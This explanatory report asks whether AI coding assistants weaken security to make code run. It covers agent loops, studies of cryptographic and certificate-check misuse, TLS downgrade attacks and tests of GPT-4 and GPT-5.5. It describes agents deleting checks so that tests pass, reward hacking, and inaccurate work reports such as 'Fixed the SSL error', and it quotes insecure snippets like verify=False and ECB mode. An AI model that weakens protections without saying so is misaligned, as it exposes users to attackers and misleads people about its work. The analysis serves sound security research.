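# Do AI coding assistants silently weaken security to make code run?

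## What counts as silently weakening security

AI coding assistants are programs that use large language models to write and change software. Some only suggest lines for a programmer to accept. Many now also run the code, read any errors, and edit again until the program works. One way to make the code run is to remove the security protection that is blocking it. For example, if an encrypted connection fails because the program cannot confirm the server's identity, turning off that check will usually make the connection succeed. Human programmers did this well before AI, but when an assistant does it, the user does not type the change and may learn of it only from the assistant's closing message, or not at all.

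A security guarantee is a property that software should keep even against an attacker, such as "only the real server can read this message". Weakening means a change to existing code, or a choice in new code, that leaves a guarantee the task requires missing or too easy to break. The definition depends on the task because a throwaway script that reads public weather data needs much less protection than a payroll system.

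### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop, with little human input between steps. The model produces only text, and an ordinary program around it turns some of that text into actions. Bolin (2026) describes this loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The program sends the model the user's request, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a shell command. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the accumulated text and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

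*How Claude Code works*, published by the AI company Anthropic, describes what its agent might do when told to "fix the failing tests". It might run the test suite, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent's main feedback here is error messages and test results, so an edit that fixes the fault and an edit that deletes the check that reported it can produce identical feedback, because both make the error disappear. In the simplest kind of loop, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the model itself decides when to stop, either because it "judges it has completed the task" or because it needs more context.

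Each turn ends with a message to the user. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it leaves on the machine, but the closing message signals the end of the work. That message often serves as a work report, the agent's own account of what it changed, checked and achieved. Users can look further. Claude Code, for example, can ask before every file edit or edit without asking, and it saves each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer. Users who read only the work report depend on it to learn of a weakening they could have spotted in the edits, and work reports are not always accurate.

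Developers often train models on programming tasks and score each attempt by whether the tests pass. Reward hacking means earning a good score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. It overlaps only partly with weakening security. An agent that stores the expected answers so that a calculator passes its tests is reward hacking, but it doesn't weaken any security guarantee. An agent can also weaken security without gaming a score, for example by copying an outdated cipher out of habit.

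### Why a passing test says little about attackers

A functional test runs the program and compares what happens with what should happen. This works well for most features, but not for security. In a talk published as *Security in the Real World* (1999), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier compared a word processor with an encryption product. A tester can check whether the word processor prints by pressing the print button and looking at the paper. But watching the encryption product encrypt and decrypt a file doesn't show whether anyone else could read it. Schneier's earlier essay, *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* (1997), makes the same point with a safe, which may open for a safecracker as well as for the correct combination.

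Ordinary testing covers normal use and some random faults, but not deliberate attacks. Schneier describes an adversary who repeatedly makes "exactly the wrong thing fail at exactly the wrong time". A thousand satisfied users are no evidence that software can withstand this adversary, because none of them was trying to break in.

Tests can find security flaws if developers write them to behave like an attacker. Schneier's further claim that no amount of beta testing will find one is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of test. *Requirements-driven Testing*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP, distinguishes positive testing, which confirms that a protection works as stated, from negative testing, which looks for flaws through deliberate misuse. A test that presents a forged certificate and expects the program to reject it would expose a missing certificate check.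 But such a test covers only the attack its writer thought of, and it has to exist before the agent starts work. If the suite contains only functional tests, running it won't show the agent that a protection is missing.

### Three claims and two meanings of "silent"

The title question contains three claims that each need their own evidence: that the assistant weakened a security guarantee, that it did so to get the code running, and that it did not tell the user.

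Showing that an assistant weakened a security guarantee requires examining what the code is for, because the same algorithm can be unsafe in one task and harmless in another. MD5, an old hash function (a function that condenses data into a short fingerprint), is a poor choice for storing passwords but does no harm in a script that looks for accidental duplicates among a person's own photographs.

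Motive is harder to establish, because weak code does not show why it was written. A model may use an outdated cipher because that cipher was common in its training text, even if no error occurred. A log helps if it shows an error, then an edit that removes a protection, then a pass, but the edit may not have been a response to the error. A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Researchers give the same model the same task with and without the obstacle, and count how often the protection disappears. Here, "in order to" refers to that kind of dependence and assumes nothing about what a model wants.

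A researcher who keeps only the assistant's code, and not its messages to the user, cannot determine whether it told the user that it had weakened security.

"Silent" has two senses. A weakening is unseen by tests if the code passes its functional tests despite lacking a security guarantee. It is undisclosed if the assistant does not tell the user about it. If an agent turns off a security check, passes every test and explains the change in its report, the weakening is unseen by tests but disclosed. A weakening can also be caught by a security test but remain undisclosed because the agent leaves the failure out of its report.

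Disclosure also comes in degrees. "Adjusted the SSL settings" may be true, but most readers wouldn't know from it what protection they had lost (SSL is the older name for the protocol that protects web connections). A comment in the source file is a disclosure too, but the user may not read it. Any study that counts disclosures has to decide which of these count. "Undisclosed" describes only the message, not the reason for the omission, which could be brevity, a lost detail or something closer to concealment.

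### The forms a weakening takes

Three forms recur.

- A weaker primitive. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a cryptographic primitive as a low-level algorithm that serves as a building block for larger schemes; ciphers, hash functions and random-number generators are examples. One case: the package for a modern password hash will not install, so the assistant stores passwords with MD5.
- A disabled check. The protection exists, and the code switches it off or skips it. One case: a router downloads its new firmware with an option that tells the download tool to accept any certificate.
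- A stubbed verification. A stub is placeholder code that stands where a real check should be. One case: the entire body of a function named `verify_signature` is `return True`.

The router example comes from *Improper Certificate Validation*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the non-profit MITRE. A stub may mislead a reader more than a disabled check does, because a function with the right name, called in the right place, looks like finished protection.

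Any of the three can also occur in a fallback, code that switches to another, often weaker, mode when the preferred one fails. If the preferred mode works during testing, the fallback doesn't run, so the test won't reveal the problem.

A plain mistake can do the same damage. Apple once shipped a misplaced "goto" instruction that made its software skip certificate validation. MITRE observes that the code's indentation did not match what the code did, which could have hidden the fault from human reviewers. The program would have run with the check in place. API misuse, calling a security library in a way that runs but does not give the intended protection, is often this sort of mistake. The same entry in MITRE's catalogue shows code that uses the library to confirm that a certificate is valid but never compares the name on the certificate with the name of the server. That code would accept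 an impostor with a valid certificate for some other name.

Code may also lack a protection because nobody wrote one. MITRE's *Protection Mechanism Failure* sorts failures into "missing", where the application has no mechanism against a class of attack, "insufficient", where the mechanism does not cover everything intended, and "ignored", where the product uses the mechanism elsewhere but not on some path through the code. These labels describe the state of a program, not how it got there. Suppose a user asks for a page that lists invoices, does not say who may see it, and gets a page with no login. The protection is missing, but whether the task called for one is debatable. If the user had asked for "staff only" and the assistant had dropped the login after it kept failing, the finished page might be identical, but the assistant would have weakened a guarantee.

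### One certificate error, three responses

An example shows how some of the claims can be true without the others. A company keeps its invoices on an internal server. An employee asks a coding agent for a Python program that fetches them over HTTPS using Requests, a widely used library for web connections. The first run fails with a certificate error.

HTTPS uses the TLS protocol to secure connections. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, lists the properties TLS should provide. The server proves its identity (authentication), only the two endpoints can see the data (confidentiality), and nobody can alter the data without detection (integrity). These properties should hold even if an attacker controls the whole network.

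Authentication usually relies on a certificate, a file that ties a name to a cryptographic key and is signed by an organisation called a certificate authority. TLS certificate verification checks that an encrypted connection leads to the named server. The program confirms that the certificate traces back to an authority on its trusted list and that the name matches. The company in this example signs its own certificates, and its private authority is not on the list that comes with Requests. The library therefore raises an `SSLError` and fetches nothing, as it is designed to do.

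The agent can now do one of three things.

(a) It can install the missing authority by getting the company's authority certificate from a trustworthy place, such as the IT department's managed files, and passing its location to Requests with `verify='/path/to/certfile'`. This keeps verification on. In *Enabling certificate verification by default for stdlib http clients*, Gaynor (2014) proposed that Python's built-in web clients check certificates by default, and likewise recommended custom trusted authorities over disabled validation for servers with unusual certificates.

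(b) It can write `verify=False` and say so: "I turned off certificate checking to get past the error. An impostor could now read or change this traffic. Please send me the company's certificate so I can turn checking back on."

(c) It can write `verify=False` and report: "Fixed the SSL error. The invoices now download correctly."

Suppose the functional test requests the invoice page and expects a list of invoices with the status code 200, which means success. All three versions pass. Similarly, in the examples in Requests' *Advanced Usage*, a request with certificate checking on and one with `verify=False` both print `<Response [200]>`.

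Versions (b) and (c) no longer authenticate the server. According to the Requests documentation, the library will then accept any certificate the server presents, including one that has expired or carries the wrong name, which exposes the program to a man-in-the-middle attack. In such an attack, someone between the program and the server impersonates the server, reads the traffic and passes it on, with or without changes. The traffic is still encrypted, but one endpoint of the encrypted connection may be the attacker, so the program also loses confidentiality and integrity against that attacker.

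Inspecting the code cannot separate (b) from (c), because the code is the same. GitHub's *Request without certificate validation*, a rule for the company's code-scanning tool, marks every use of `verify=False` as unsafe, so it would flag both versions. Requests makes its connections through the urllib3 library, whose *Security* documentation describes an `InsecureRequestWarning` for every unverified https request when the program runs. The warning may end up in a log that the employee never opens, and it does not by itself make a test fail.

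(b) and (c) differ only in the work report. After (b), the employee can supply the certificate or accept the risk for an afternoon of local testing, a use that Requests allows for. After (c), the employee has no reason to think there is a decision to make, and the setting can remain in the program when it goes into daily use.

Studies of coding assistants differ in what they keep, whether code, logs or messages, and that limits which of the claims they can test.

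| Kind of evidence | Did it weaken a guarantee? | Was it to get the code running? | Did it leave the user untold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record from before AI | Yes, for human developers and protocols | Where people recorded their reasons | No, since no assistant took part |
| Experiments on single answers | Yes | No, if the model never meets an error | Only if researchers also read the text around the code |
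| Experiments on repair | Yes, by comparing code before and after | Partly, since a fault prompts the edit | Only if researchers keep the model's explanation |
| Experiments on agents | Yes | Yes, if researchers vary the obstacle | Yes, if they keep the work report |
| Incidents and audits | Yes | Only if a log of the session survives | Only if the messages survive |
| Records of real use | Only if someone examines the code | Partly, from the order of events | Yes, by comparing report and log |
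| Tests and training aimed at disclosure | Often fixed in advance by the design | Depends on the task | Yes |

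## How developers and protocols gave up security before AI

Programmers ran into errors like the one in the invoice example long before coding assistants existed, and some of them removed the check to get past the error. Researchers found checks missing from banking apps and online shops, and found programmers on public forums advising each other to remove them. The designers of TLS had a related problem with programs that retried failed connections with weaker security.

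### Certificate checks in shops, banks and cloud tools

Many programs besides browsers make encrypted connections. An online shop contacts a payment company and a phone app contacts a bank, and each has to confirm that it has reached the right server. *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues, 2012) tested whether such programs did so. The researchers diverted each program's connection to their own server, which posed as the real one and offered three certificates. One had the right name, but the researchers had signed it themselves. Another was self-signed and had the wrong name. The third came from a recognised authority but was for an unrelated domain. A program that checks properly refuses all three. When a program connected anyway, the researchers read its source code, or took the compiled program apart, to find out why.

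Many well-known products failed. Chase bank's Android app would have given customers' login details to anyone running a malicious Wi-Fi access point. Amazon's and PayPal's software kits for merchants, which carry customers' payment details, accepted impostor servers, as did most payment modules in shopping-cart packages such as ZenCart and PrestaShop. Amazon's Java library for managing its rented cloud computers failed because it relied on faulty shared code, and every other program that used that code had the same hole. Because the paper is a collection of cases, it is less useful for measuring how often protection disappears than for explaining how it happens.

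The underlying cryptographic libraries were mostly sound. Georgiev and colleagues put most of the blame on the confusing options developers use to control them. cURL, a widely used tool for fetching data, had two settings with similar names. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` takes true or false. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` takes a number, and its safe default is 2, which makes cURL compare the name on the certificate with the name of the server. Amazon's code set it to `true`, intending to turn this check on. That value silently became 1, which turned the comparison off and only confirmed that the certificate contained some name.

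PayPal made the same mistake while fixing an earlier one. An older version of one of its kits set both options to `FALSE`. In April 2012 the company released a version that set both to `TRUE`. This would have looked like a security fix to anyone comparing the two versions, but it restored only the check on who had signed the certificate and still left out the check on the name.

One Java interface silently skipped the name check whenever a certain field was empty, and the only warning was deep in a reference guide. Python's built-in web clients at that time did not check certificates at all. Their documentation warned of this in a bright pink box, but developers of high-security applications used them anyway. Gaynor's 2014 proposal addressed these clients.

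In most of these cases, developers wanted the protection but misused the API. But Georgiev and colleagues also describe many developers who deliberately disabled certificate validation while assuring users, and other programs, that SSL was in place. Those developers weakened security without disclosing it, though not necessarily in response to an error.

The paper's first lesson is that proper unit tests, which check individual parts of a program, should have exposed most of these faults during development. The makers of payment software and banking apps had apparently never tested whether their software rejected a certificate for the wrong domain.

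### What thousands of Android apps did with encryption

In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues tried to count the apps that misused cryptography. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store between May and July 2012 and found that 15,134 used Java's cryptographic functions. To avoid counting the same fault many times, they left out apps whose only cryptography was in common third-party libraries, such as advertising code. Their tool, CryptoLint, finished analyzing 11,748 of the remaining apps and ran out of time or memory on most of the others.

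CryptoLint disassembles an app, finds each call to a cryptographic function, and traces the values passed to it back through the code to their source. If an encryption key is a constant written into the program, the tool reports it, since anyone who has the app can extract the key. It checks six such rules. Of the 11,748 apps, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one. The table splits the rule on ECB mode into two rows, and an app can appear in more than one row.

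| What the app did | Why it matters | Apps |
|---|---|---|
| Used ECB mode because the library chose it by default | Identical blocks of data look identical after encryption | 5,656 |
| Used a constant encryption key | The key is not secret | 3,644 |
| Asked for ECB mode explicitly | As above for ECB | 2,000 |
| Used a constant starting value in CBC mode | Identical messages look identical after encryption | 1,932 |
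| Used fewer than 1,000 rounds to turn a password into a key | Guessing the password is cheaper | 1,636 |
| Started a secure random-number generator from a constant | The "random" output is predictable | 1,629 |
| Used a constant salt (a value mixed in with each password) | An attacker can prepare guesses in advance | 1,574 |

The largest row is the most relevant to coding assistants. ECB and CBC are modes, which are ways of applying a cipher to data longer than one block. A developer who requested AES, a sound cipher, from Android's library without specifying a mode got ECB. The app compiled and its encrypted data decrypted correctly. Nearly half of the analysed apps used this insecure default, which took no error to trigger and which the developers probably didn't choose.

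Such faults can be slow to go away. Egele and colleagues followed two years of changes to one password manager, whose source code was public. The earliest versions used ECB. The developer then moved to CBC but wrote a constant starting value into the app. Later versions generated the starting value at random, but with the ordinary random-number generator instead of the secure one that cryptography requires. Each version was better than the one before, and all of them presumably stored and returned passwords as users expected.

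The 88% figure counts broken rules in compiled programs, so it doesn't show why developers broke them and indicates little about harm. Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022), in *To Fix or Not to Fix*, note that studies of Android apps had put the misuse rate between 87% and 96% without examining how valid or severe the findings were. Some were certainly real. Egele and colleagues could decrypt the network traffic of a game with at least 50 million installations, using a key that CryptoLint extracted from it. But a Google library used a constant starting value only to obscure licence information, which hardly needs strong secrecy, so that broken rule barely counts as a weakening.

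### Forum answers that removed the error and the protection

In *Secure Coding Practices in Java*, Meng, Nagy and colleagues (2018) show programmers meeting an error and removing a protection to clear it, which neither the Android study nor the certificate study shows. They studied Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers post questions and can mark one answer to each as accepted. Starting from 22,195 posts that mentioned Java and security, they kept those with code and an accepted answer, discarded irrelevant ones by hand, and read the remaining 503, which dated from 2008 to 2016.

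Twelve of the posts dealt with a setting that protects against cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In this attack, a malicious page makes a victim's browser send a request to a site where the victim is logged in, such as a bank. The browser attaches the victim's login cookie automatically, so the bank can mistake the forged request for a real one. Spring Security, a popular Java framework, therefore rejects requests that change something if they lack a secret token. If a developer has not added the token to the application, legitimate requests fail too.

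Five of the twelve posts described such program failures. In all five, the accepted answer was to disable the protection. One asker reported that this had solved the problem and added, "I have no idea why it was enabled by default".

Certificate errors produced the same pattern. Nine of the ten SSL and TLS posts that the researchers examined had accepted answers that trusted every certificate, allowed any server name, or did both. One asker defended this by arguing that the program would only connect to a single server, but an attacker could impersonate that server. Another wanted a quick solution for debugging and said it would never go into production. A different user replied that many such workarounds do end up there, and the earlier certificate studies support that reply.

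The third group concerned passwords. In three of six posts, developers accepted MD5 or SHA-1, hash functions that let an attacker with a stolen database test guesses quickly. One asker defended MD5 with a ranking of the common hash functions that reversed their order of strength.

Meng and colleagues identified 17 posts with insecure accepted answers, which had 622,922 views by August 2017. They suggest that when developers cannot meet both their security goals and practical goals such as "getting the code to run", they may put the practical ones first. The site's reputation scores and replies did not reliably steer developers toward secure answers. In one thread, the asker accepted an insecure answer from a user with a reputation score of about 55,600 over a correct one from a user with 29,000. In another, a newcomer who warned that trusting all certificates was dangerous received condescending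 replies.

The sample is small, and the 17 posts are about 3% of the 503. The researchers counted only answers they could confirm were insecure, so the true number may be higher. View counts also don't show how many people copied the code, but the researchers cite an earlier study by Fischer and colleagues, who searched 1.3 million Android apps for insecure snippets from the site and found many copies. In one exception to the pattern, an asker wanted Java code that would trust every certificate, and the accepted answer instead explained how to add the server's certificate to a trusted list, which is response (a) in the invoice example.

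### What models may have learned from this code

Companies train code-writing models on large collections of text and public code, much of it written by people working under these conditions. The models plausibly learned those people's habits along with the syntax, but this is an inference. None of these three studies could have tested it, because all of them appeared before today's assistants.

One way a model could learn this habit is by seeing it often in training code. If much of the Java code that encrypts something leaves the mode to the library, a model that reproduces common patterns will often do the same. The Android study supports this only indirectly, because it covered compiled apps from a store, and most of their source code was probably never published. It shows what developers habitually wrote, but the public code in training collections may be better or worse.

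The other way assistants can learn to weaken security is from fixes for error messages, and Stack Overflow is the better evidence for this. Posts there often pair an error with the change that made it go away. An agent is in a similar situation when it hits an error mid-task and has to deal with it in the next edit. If the accepted answer in the training text is to disable the check, the agent's next edit is likely to do the same.

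Models may copy the faults only in part, because the same threads contain warnings and correct answers, and developers train models further after the first stage, partly to change such behaviour. To establish that the faults come from the training text, researchers would have to vary that text and compare the resulting models. Measurements of misuse in model-written code, which the next section covers, can show that the faults recur but not where they came from.

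### Retrying a failed connection with an older version

Browser makers, like individual developers, gave up security to make software work, and their code ran on hundreds of millions of computers.

A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client (such as a browser) and the server agree how to protect the connection. The client offers the protocol versions and sets of algorithms it supports, and the server picks from them. This lets new software communicate with old software, but it means keeping old options available. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) describes a typical downgrade attack, where somebody on the network interferes with the handshake messages so that the two sides end up in a weaker mode than they support and prefer.

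The POODLE attack exploited a workaround for buggy servers. Some servers failed when a browser offered a recent version of TLS, instead of picking an older version as they should have. Browser makers responded by having browsers retry with successively older versions. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014), the advisory that disclosed the problem, calls this a "downgrade dance". The last version tried was SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS. Google's public announcement, *This POODLE bites* (2014), says SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old and that nearly all browsers still supported it.

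In ordinary negotiation, the browser and server authenticated the choice of version as part of the handshake, but the retry bypassed this safeguard. A failed attempt looked the same to the browser whether the server was old, the network had dropped a message, or an attacker had blocked it, and the browser handled every failure as if the server were old. An attacker who could cause failures could therefore force the connection down to SSL 3.0, even when both sides supported a much better version. A design flaw in SSL 3.0's encryption then allowed the attacker to recover data such as login cookies.

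In *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks*, Moeller and Langley (2015) grant that retrying with an older protocol version can be a useful last resort for reaching servers that really are old. They also point out that ordinary network glitches could trigger a retry, so some connections lost protection with no attacker present.

### Weak options that stayed in the software

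FREAK and Logjam, two attacks published in 2015, relied on "export-grade" cryptography rather than retries. This cryptography was left over from when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. Alashwali and Rasmussen give its key limits as 512 bits for public-key encryption and 40 bits for symmetric encryption, where both sides share one key. Keys of these lengths are far too short to resist a modern attacker. Up-to-date browsers had stopped offering these options, but some servers still accepted them to support old clients.

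Logjam was possible because, in TLS 1.2 and earlier, the server's signature covered its key material but not the set of algorithms it had selected. An attacker who tampered with the opening messages could make the server select export-grade cryptography even though the browser had offered only strong options. The browser would then receive weak key material with a valid signature and continue the connection. FREAK affected a different key-exchange method and also required a bug in the client, which accepted a weak key in a message that should not have been there.

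At the end of the handshake, both sides compared their records of it, which should have exposed the tampering. But the comparison relied on keys derived from the weakened exchange, so an attacker who could break those keys quickly enough could also forge the comparison and hide the tampering.

### A taxonomy of fifteen attacks

Alashwali and Rasmussen classified fifteen published downgrade attacks on protocols from SSL 2.0 in the 1990s to a draft of TLS 1.3. They sorted the attacks by what each one downgraded, the flaw it exploited, the method it used, and its impact.

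- Element: the thing that gets weaker, which can be an algorithm, the protocol version, or the entire TLS layer.
- Vulnerability: the source of the flaw, in an implementation, in the protocol's design, or in the arrangement of trusted parties around it.
- Method: what the attacker does to the messages, which is to modify, drop or inject them.
- Damage: whether a main guarantee is broken, or the two sides merely end up with a less preferred mode that nobody has broken yet.

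POODLE downgraded the protocol version by dropping messages, while FREAK and Logjam downgraded the algorithm by modifying them. Thirteen of the fifteen attacks broke a security guarantee, although the taxonomy classifies theoretical attacks by their worst-case damage.

Email is the plainest example of losing the whole encryption layer. Mail servers often start a connection unencrypted and then try to upgrade it to TLS. If the upgrade fails, many continue without encryption, a policy known as failing open. The taxonomy cites a measurement study that found corrupted upgrade commands affecting more than 41,000 mail servers. The mail still arrived, so neither sender nor recipient had an obvious sign that it had travelled unencrypted.

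### How protocol designers responded

The quickest remedy for POODLE was to turn off SSL 3.0. Möller and colleagues note that this avoids the attack completely, but they expected some operators to need it for a while longer. For those operators, the advisory recommended a signal that marks a connection attempt as a retry.

Moeller and Langley turned the signal into a standard, RFC 7507. A client that falls back to an older version adds a special value to its opening message. An old server ignores the value, so the connection still goes ahead. A server that supports a newer version than the one offered refuses the connection with an `inappropriate_fallback` alert, because the fallback was unnecessary. The alert does not prove an attack, since a glitch can also cause a fallback, and a client that retries because of glitches should then go back to its highest version.

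The signal protects a connection only if both sides support it, and the standard recommends it but does not require it. Moeller and Langley accept that a client might leave it out while a new version is being introduced, if a slightly weaker connection is better than none. They also say that it does not replace proper version negotiation.

Rescorla's TLS 1.3 standard fixed the negotiation by having the server sign a running fingerprint of every handshake message, starting with the client's opening offer. Both sides compute the fingerprint, so if an attacker changes the list of algorithms, the signature no longer matches. This closes the gap that Logjam used, where the signature covered the key material but not the selected algorithms.

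A signature of this kind cannot help if an attacker gets the two sides to use an older version that lacks it. TLS 1.3 therefore adds a downgrade marker. When a server that supports 1.3 agrees to an older version, it writes a fixed pattern into the last eight bytes of the random value it sends the client. A client that also supports 1.3 ends the connection if it finds the pattern, because the two sides should have agreed on 1.3. The marker is in the random value because older versions already signed that value in their stronger key exchanges. The protection is weaker in an older type of exchange that has no such signature.

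Software can leave the marker out and still appear to work. A 2018 entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker contains the output of a test tool run against a server. The server passed the basic connection test, but it had not set the marker, so it failed the two tests that checked for it in TLS 1.0 and 1.1 connections.

The most lasting remedy is to delete the weak modes. Packt's textbook chapter *TLS version 1.3* counts 319 sets of algorithms across all versions up to 1.2, many of them outdated and insecure, and describes how the 2018 version removed unsafe and unused options. The standard that retired TLS 1.0 and 1.1 also made RFC 7507 obsolete. *New Protocols Using TLS Must Require TLS 1.3* (Salz and Aviram, 2026) goes further for new designs, which may no longer treat TLS 1.3 as optional. Old servers and clients remain in use after a standard changes, so the markers are still needed.

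### How far the comparison with coding assistants holds

None of these sources on TLS mentions coding assistants. The analogy helps show the structure of the problem, but it is not evidence of how often assistants weaken security.

POODLE and response (c) of the invoice example follow a similar pattern. An attempt fails, and the program or agent treats the failure as a compatibility problem and tries something weaker. It stops trying alternatives once the weaker mode works. The browser in POODLE received a working connection and the agent received a list of invoices, but neither result showed that protection had been lost.

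The largest difference is the cause of the failure. A downgrade attacker makes the connection fail on purpose, while an assistant usually meets an ordinary fault, such as a private certificate authority missing from a list. The cause affects the immediate risk, because an attacker who has forced a browser down to SSL 3.0 is already on the network, but there may be nobody to exploit the weakness for months when an agent turns off certificate checking in a test environment.

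The difference is smaller than it first appears. Glitches could also trigger the browser's fallback, so a connection could be weakened without an attacker, who was needed only to exploit it. Certificate errors, in turn, sometimes do come from an attack. An impostor with the wrong certificate produces the same kind of error as a company that signs its own, and an agent that has only the error message may be unable to tell them apart, just as the browser could not tell a glitch from an attack. If the agent responds to the error by turning off the check, it removes the protection against impostors that the check exists to provide.

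In other respects, an assistant's edit is harder to deal with than a protocol fallback. A fallback affects only one connection, but `verify=False` stays in the program and affects every connection until somebody removes it. A browser's fallback was also a fixed rule in one place, so the browser's makers could find and delete it. An agent isn't limited to a fixed set of weak modes. It can choose an option that the library offers, but it can also write its own function that always returns "valid", which the library's maintainers can't remove.

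Some of these remedies carry over to AI assistants better than others, for the same reason. Removing old algorithms from a library stops both people and assistants from selecting them there. The fallback signal resembles disclosure, since the client uses it to tell the server that the current attempt is second best. Researchers have tried giving agents reporting channels for a similar purpose. But a TLS server can compare the client's offer with its own highest version and refuse an unnecessary fallback, while a user who reads only "Fixed the SSL error" has nothing similar to check that message against.

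## Experiments on single answers: cryptography and certificate checks

The most direct way to learn whether AI assistants write code with weak security is to ask a model for a program once and inspect the answer, without running the program and sending the errors back. Researchers have done this with several generations of models, so the results can show which mistakes newer models no longer make.

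### ChatGPT and Java's security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 in September 2023, when it was the newest model behind ChatGPT. They wrote 48 tasks covering 16 security functions in five Java libraries. Two come with Java itself: JCA, for cryptography, and JSSE, for TLS connections. The other three handle OAuth access to Google accounts (OAuth lets an app act for a user without learning the password), fingerprint login, and checks for tampered phones and apps. Each task stated a goal without advice on how to reach it safely, because the researchers wanted to know what an ordinary developer would get.

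The researchers collected 30 answers to each task and discarded programs that did not compile or used the wrong library, leaving 946 programs. They searched these for misuse by hand and also ran a scanner called CryptoGuard on the JCA and JSSE programs. About 70% of the programs contained at least one misuse. The rate was 62% for JCA, 85% for JSSE, and 100% for Google OAuth and fingerprint login. For 23 of the tasks, every program they checked contained a misuse.

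The 20 types of misuse they found vary widely in severity. The fingerprint programs all accepted the fingerprint as a plain yes or no instead of using it to unlock a cryptographic key, which mainly helps an attacker who already has full control of the phone. The certificate faults are more serious. Every program that opened a TLS connection failed to check the server's name, and most programs written solely to validate certificates accepted any certificate. Some name-checking programs contained a stub method that always returned `true`, disclosed only in the code comment "Here, we simply trust every server".

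The 62% rate for JCA is close to the 64% that an earlier study found in more than 2,000 open-source Java projects. Mousavi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have reproduced what it learned from such code. The match is weak evidence for this, since one figure is a percentage of programs and the other is a percentage of individual uses of the library.

### Two faults in programs that work

GPT-4 often wrote encryption keys directly into the program. In one example, the key came from this line:

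`byte[] key = "ThisIsASecretKey".getBytes("UTF-8");`

The program used the phrase as an AES key, which AES accepts because the phrase has exactly 16 characters. A test that encrypts a message, decrypts it and compares the result with the original will pass, as it would with any other key of the right length. But the encryption doesn't keep the data confidential because, as with the Android apps, anyone who has a copy of the program can extract the key.

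The same fault can also break integrity. GPT-4 used constant keys in message authentication codes, which are short tags computed from a message and a secret key so that the recipient can detect tampering. An attacker who knows the key can change the message and compute a valid tag for it.

The other fault is an insecure cipher mode:

`Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/ECB/PKCS5Padding");`

ECB leaks information even if the key is random and well guarded, because identical blocks of data still look identical after encryption. Suppose a clinic encrypts its patients' test results this way and each result fills one block. Someone who steals the database can't decrypt the results but can tell which patients have the same one. A thief who is also a patient and knows their own result can therefore tell who else has it. Decryption still works, so the clinic's software tests would pass. Most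 of GPT-4's programs for ordinary symmetric encryption used ECB, the default that many of the Android apps had used.

### The same tasks with GPT-5.5

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reused the JCA and JSSE part of this test, which has 12 functions with three wordings each. They gave the tasks to an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They tested each model in 11 settings, which presented the task alone, with an instruction to write secure code, or with various kinds of reference material. Each model wrote 30 programs per wording in each setting. This made 1,080 programs per model in each setting and 23,760 in total.

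A program counted as valid if it compiled and used the intended library. One of the researchers reviewed every valid program without seeing CryptoGuard's findings, then re-examined the programs where their findings differed from CryptoGuard's.

When the models received only the task, 36.6% of GPT-5.5's valid programs and 58.5% of Llama's contained a misuse. GPT-4's misuse rates under nearly the same rules were 62% on the JCA functions and 85% on the JSSE ones, so GPT-5.5 is a clear improvement. But only 59.8% of GPT-5.5's attempts were both valid and free of known misuse. It ran with its reasoning turned off and may do better with reasoning on.

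GPT-4 sometimes chose RSA keys of 512 or 1,024 bits, too short to resist a determined attacker, for public-key encryption and digital signatures. The researchers found no misuse by either newer model in these two functions. They also detected no mistakes in GPT-5.5's random number generation. Most of its remaining mistakes were in turning passwords into keys, storing keys and opening TLS connections. Llama did much worse on connections, with a misuse in every valid program it wrote to open one, check the server's name or validate a certificate.

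Lu and colleagues point out that the difficult functions require several decisions that the task does not mention. To turn a password into a key, for instance, a program needs a random salt, enough rounds of hashing and a safe way to handle the password. The format of the test may also account for part of the count. The prompt asked for a complete program in a single class, with a main function to test it, and the easiest way to give such a program a password is to write one into the code. This does no harm in a demonstration, but it weakens security if a developer copies the code into a product.

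### Instructions and reference material

In most of the other settings, Lu and colleagues searched a collection of 2,954 passages for the five that best matched the task and added them to the prompt. The collection held Java's reference documentation, official developer guides, a little OWASP guidance, 20 code examples and 13 short descriptions of known misuses. Some searches matched keywords, and others used a model to match passages by meaning. The table gives the share of valid programs that contained a misuse.

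| Added to the task | Llama-3.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| One instruction to write secure, modern code | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Passages found by keyword | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Passages found by meaning (three search models) | 25.8–29.5% | 5.6–14.2% |
| Passages chosen by a researcher | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Reference documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
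| Descriptions of known misuses only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

A single instruction to avoid insecure or outdated algorithms and modes halved GPT-5.5's misuse rate, though it gave no other technical information. The model could evidently have made many of the safer choices from the start. The instruction helped Llama much less, because Llama needed examples to copy. Reference documentation helped GPT-5.5 less than the instruction did, perhaps because such pages mostly explain how to call a function, not which options to avoid.

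The descriptions in the prompt covered the same 13 types of misuse that the researchers used for scoring, which limits what the zero in the last row can show. It shows that GPT-5.5 can avoid faults described in its prompt, but it is no evidence about unlisted faults.

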